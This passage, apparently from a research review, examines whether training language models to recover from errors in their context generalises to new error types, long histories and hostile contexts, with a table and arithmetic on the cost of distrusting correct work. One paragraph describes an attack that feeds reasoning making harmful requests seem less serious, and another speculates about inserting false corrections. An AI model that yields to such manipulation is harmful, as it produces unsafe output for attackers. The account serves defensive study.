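The trained models often did better on new subjects, but this doesn't show that they can recover from new kinds of error. When Nam and colleagues moved from school science to graduate-level science, the error was still a wrong option stated in the same way. Reflective Recovery, trained only on maths, beat its baseline on a programming benchmark by 1.5 points for the smaller model and 2.2 for the larger. *Replan for Error Recovery* (2026) reports that recovery training for a 2-billion-parameter robot model carried over to other simulators and to real tasks, but the errors were of only a few types, all in pick-and-place work.

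Learning to recover from some types of error may help less with new types. In Anwar and colleagues' experiments, training regression models on one kind of altered example gave them only modest protection against another. Duan and colleagues point out that different errors can need different remedies. For example, learning to close an unwanted window does not teach an agent to notice a wrong date. None of these experiments holds the task fixed while training a model on some types of error and measuring its recovery from types it has never seen.

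Recovery from errors in long histories is mostly untested. Kim and colleagues varied how much of one wrong solution the model had to read, and Zhang and colleagues found that Self-ReSET worked for unsafe beginnings of various lengths. In both cases the error was in the model's current reasoning. After hundreds of steps, an agent may need to notice that a value from step 12 is wrong, trace which later steps used it and repair their effects. It isn't clear that training on the next few tokens after a mistake teaches this.

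Self-ReSET gives encouraging but incomplete results for hostile contexts. The training used only direct requests, but the gains carried over to disguised ones. Zhang and colleagues also tried a harder attack, which supplies reasoning that makes a harmful request seem less and less serious. This attack still worked most of the time against the trained models, which responded safely in 23.5% and 37% of cases, compared with at most 10.5% for the other methods. The prompts came from existing collections, and an attacker who searched for weaknesses in these particular models would probably do better.

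Recovery training might create a new weakness. A model that has learned to abandon reasoning that looks mistaken could also abandon correct reasoning when an attacker inserts a false correction. Testing this would require planting both errors and convincing objections to correct work.

### Does distrust of the history cost anything?

Kim and colleagues also gave their models the beginnings of correct solutions. The table shows accuracy on 131 questions that every model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong.

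| Training | No beginning (%) | First 30% of a wrong solution (%) | First 30% of a correct solution (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3 | 38.3 | 70.3 |
| Medium-difficulty questions | 53.1 | 36.2 | 72.2 |
| Failure-prefix conditioning | 53.4 | 46.9 | 65.5 |

After failure-prefix training, a correct beginning raised accuracy by 12 points, compared with 20 for the original model. Kim and colleagues call this a mild trade-off. Taken at face value, their method beats training on medium-difficulty questions only if nearly 40% or more of the beginnings are wrong, which would be a very high error rate for most agents.

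However, part of this trade-off is a matter of arithmetic. Each model continued its own solutions, so for any question

$$a = a \cdot a_C + (1-a)\cdot a_W ,$$

where $a$ is the model's accuracy from scratch, and $a_C$ and $a_W$ are its accuracies when it continues from the beginning of a random correct or wrong solution. If a model solves a question half the time and recovers from 38% of wrong beginnings, it must succeed from 62% of correct ones. If training raises the first figure to 47% without changing overall accuracy, the second has to fall to 53%. The lower figure for correct beginnings may therefore mean only that the start of a solution now matters less to its outcome. To find out whether the model ignores good work, researchers would need to give every model the same correct beginnings, written by someone else.

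Other results suggest that the drawbacks depend on what the training includes. When Garg and Beck trained on sequences with 90% of the numbers damaged, accuracy on clean sequences fell from 99.9% to 60.0%. Self-ReSET, which also trained on harmless requests and rewarded helpful answers to them, left maths performance about the same or slightly better. Qwen3-8B answered 96.4% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, down from 98.8%, while the other two models became more willing to answer them. Adding ordinary examples has had mixed results. When Chen and colleagues mixed correct solutions with recoveries, accuracy improved slightly on most benchmarks, but when Kim and colleagues mixed ordinary questions with their wrong beginnings, average accuracy dropped from 44.5% to 42.3%.

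If 95% of suggestions are right and nothing distinguishes the good ones from the bad, an ideal reasoner would give each a 95% probability of being right. A model trained only on wrong suggestions would learn to put that probability near zero, and would then reject nearly all the good ones once deployed. Training on a realistic mixture would avoid this, but the mixture would contain few mistakes to practise on. A better approach is to include many right and many wrong suggestions and give the model a way to tell them apart, such as a file it can reread or a test it can run. This is meant to teach the model to check its history instead of adopting a fixed level of trust.
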